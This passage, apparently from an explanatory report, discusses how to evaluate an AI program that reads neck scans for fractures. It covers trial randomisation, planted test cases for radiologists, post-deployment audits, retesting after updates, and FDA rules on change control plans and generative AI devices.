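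Investigators can avoid most contamination by randomising radiologists, so that each one always works with the program or always without it. Colleagues still discuss cases, though, and a few unusually skilled radiologists in one group could distort the result. Randomising whole hospitals prevents nearly all contamination. It can also reveal effects on a whole department, such as false alarms that delay other patients' scans.

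Randomising in clusters requires more patients, because patients at the same hospital share scanners and staff and so tend to have similar results. The number of patients grows by this factor:

1 + (patients per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

With a correlation of 0.01, the neck trial would need:

| Unit randomised | Patients per unit | Patients needed | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
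| Patient | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Radiologist | 100 | about 40,000 | about 400 |
| Hospital | 500 | about 120,000 | about 240 |

Few investigators could recruit 240 hospitals. Randomising patients is the best way to find the program's own errors, because contamination affects the radiologists and not the program's output. If the main worry is that radiologists will come to depend on the program, randomising hospitals is worth the extra effort. The program should then also run in the control hospitals, with its output hidden, in case it fails on a scanner that only they use.

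### Planting errors on purpose

Investigators can test whether radiologists catch the program's mistakes by planting errors in a simulation, which is faster than waiting for real mistakes and can't hurt anyone. Every six months, each radiologist in the trial could read 40 old scans on the program's usual screen, with a few false outputs among them. Comparing the sessions would show whether radiologists catch fewer errors as they get used to the program. But they would know it was a test and might read more carefully than usual.

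To remove that problem, investigators would have to show radiologists false outputs during ordinary work. Deliberately telling a radiologist that a broken neck is intact seems indefensible, especially since the trial will record how radiologists respond to the program's real errors. Hospitals already rely on radiologists to catch the program's mistakes, so testing whether they do could protect many later patients, but the patient in the test would bear the risk without any benefit. The software could reveal the true output as soon as the radiologist signed the report, but that correction could fail or come after a doctor had removed the patient's neck brace. A planted false alarm is less dangerous but could still lead to unnecessary tests.

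A safer method is to slip scans from past patients, with false outputs attached, into the radiologist's queue. Airports test security staff similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Suppose that one scan in 200 is a test and each radiologist reads 50 neck scans a week. Each would see about 13 tests a year, and 100 radiologists would provide about 1,300 results. The radiologists should agree to the tests beforehand without knowing when they will come, and the software has to keep the test reports out of real records. The tests also take time away from waiting patients, so a busy emergency department should be able to switch them off.

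### Checking after deployment

If the trial goes well, hospitals can introduce the program in stages. A network of 60 hospitals might start with five, then add 15 and finally the other 40, with the order chosen at random. The hospitals still waiting are a comparison group, and a fault that appears early reaches fewer patients. Investigators should compare hospitals over the same months, because care may improve for other reasons while the program spreads.

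Once there is good evidence that the program helps, withholding it from patients is hard to justify. Hospitals can still randomise between two options that both seem reasonable, such as an old and a new version of the program. They could also randomise whether radiologists see the output before or after giving a first reading, to learn which order helps them catch more of the program's real errors.

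Random checks of agreed cases should continue for as long as hospitals use the program. If ten hospitals each check ten agreed "no fracture" scans a week, and 1% of those scans contain a missed fracture, the hospitals will find about ten in ten weeks. If the rate doubles, they will find about 20. At the old rate, they would find 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. A single hospital would expect to find one missed fracture in ten weeks before the change and two after it, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance, so the hospitals have to pool their results.

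Amoei and colleagues recommend that day-to-day reviewers check cases with known warning signs, such as an unsupported citation or a rare illness, instead of a fixed share of all cases. This finds more errors per hour, but only the kinds that the warning signs cover. They also want hospitals to keep using random samples from practice to measure the errors that the model and clinicians share. A model can improve on average while its remaining errors shift towards the cases that clinicians get wrong, which would make it less useful to them. Hospitals need both kinds of check, and the random sample matters most for finding errors that nobody has foreseen.

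Hospitals should also decide beforehand what will make them suspend the program. Reasonable triggers include a confirmed error that could paralyse a patient and is likely to recur, a rate of shared misses above a set limit, and a sudden rise in missing outputs. Amoei and colleagues recommend giving named people the power to pause a tool. They need a plan for reading scans without it, since a department that has cut staff because of the program may be unable to switch it off safely.

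### Retesting after updates

An update can raise a program's accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version finds 950 of 1,000 stored fractures and the new one finds 960. The new version may have gained 40 fractures and lost 30 that the old one found:

950 + 40 − 30 = 960

A radiologist should look at those 30 before any hospital installs the update. The scans that reviewers checked during the trial are well suited to this test, as long as the company can't train the program on them. The test should also include recent cases, because scanners and patients change.

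In the US, a company generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get approval for certain future changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the FDA issued in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. First, the company describes the specific changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out how it will develop, test and release them, including the results an update must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and says how it will limit the risks. The current version, from August 2025, has the same three parts.

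For the neck program, a plan might allow the company to retrain the model on scans from a new make of scanner. The company could commit to testing each update on scans from three hospitals that supplied no training data, and to releasing it only if sensitivity has not fallen, either overall or in patients with ankylosing spondylitis. Under the 2024 text, failing to meet the preset criteria could be a deviation from the plan. A deviation generally puts the device in breach of US law, and the FDA can then seize it.

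The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the recommendations for writing these plans are not binding. If a plan's only criterion is a minimum sensitivity, an update that misses 30 fractures the previous version found, but finds 40 it missed, will pass. Hospitals should ask companies for a list of the cases whose results changed, whether or not the plan requires one.

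The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft. The agency published it in January 2025, and MedTech Dive reports that it covers transparency, bias and monitoring after deployment. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version in the lower of two priority groups. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency moved it to the top group in its fiscal 2027 list, published in October 2026. The FDA therefore aims to finish it within about a year.

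Change control plans cover changes that a company can describe in advance. A continuously learning system, which keeps training on new patients' data while in use, is harder to test because its behaviour may differ between the first and last patients in a trial. The CONSORT-AI group discussed such systems at length but left them out of the guideline. Liu and colleagues explain that the field was at an early stage, with no tangible examples in healthcare, and that the group would return to the subject in later versions. Until then, investigators can freeze such a system at intervals, number each frozen version and report its errors separately.

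Products built on language models can change even if they don't learn from patients. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the safeguards and the screen design. Another company often supplies the underlying model, so the firm selling the medical product may have little control over when that model changes. Hospitals should require notice of all such changes and rerun their stored cases after each one.

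### Cost, delay and lighter evaluation

The most obvious objection to a trial like this is the reviewers' workload. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every scan, checking the AI group's 1,500 scans takes 500 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 10,000. The control group needs similar checks, which roughly doubles both figures. That is still a lot of specialist time, and hospitals short of radiologists may struggle to provide it. A smaller random sample would save time but make the estimate of missed fractures less precise. Investigators with a tight budget would do better to check only a random sample of the disagreements than to skip the agreed cases altogether.

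Delay can harm patients too. If the program prevents one serious error per 100 patients, a network that scans 100,000 people a year fails to prevent 1,000 serious errors for each year it waits. Waiting protects patients if the program causes more errors than it prevents. Nobody knows which is true before the trial, so the decision to wait should not rest on either assumption. For a program that has done well in audits and silent trials, a staged rollout in random order is a good compromise because patients can start to benefit while investigators are still collecting evidence.

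Trials take years and companies update software every few months, so investigators can't repeat a trial for every update, and its error rates may not apply to the version on sale when it ends. But many of its findings will last longer, such as which patients the program makes more errors on and whether radiologists notice its mistakes. Investigators can also test later versions on the checked scans. They can keep a trial running and add new versions as they appear, which avoids recruiting hospitals again each time. A completely redesigned product would still need a new trial.

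The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about medical devices that use generative AI before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including reviews of sampled outputs by clinicians, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). The agency published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. According to Mondaq, the evidence for a device could range from tests on old patient data to a randomised trial.

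That exchange would be reasonable only if the monitoring happened and included outputs nobody questioned. Companies have less reason to pay for thorough checks once a product is on sale, and incident reports are a poor substitute.

Industry groups worry about rules that are too strict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, who have money at stake, but it also represents healthcare providers. Its general point is sound, because months spent checking a harmless tool leave specialists less time to check dangerous ones.

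Lighter evaluation makes sense when errors are minor, easy to see and easy to reverse. A program that drafts appointment reminders doesn't need a 20,000-patient trial with a safety board. It could start with a short pilot, stored outputs and a small random check each month. Clinician review is a weaker reason to relax the rules. Under guidance updated in January 2026, the FDA may not enforce its device rules for some software that makes diagnostic recommendations if a healthcare provider is involved, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). This doesn't cover software that analyses the image itself, so the neck program would not qualify. For software that does qualify, the approach relies on clinicians to catch wrong recommendations, which they often fail to do in experiments.

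A tool's risk can also change without an update if staff start using it for a different purpose. A hospital might introduce a program that summarises records to help doctors prepare for routine appointments, and a year later find emergency staff using it to check for drug allergies. An omission that was a nuisance in the clinic could then kill a patient, so the hospital would need to stop that use or test whether the program is safe for it.
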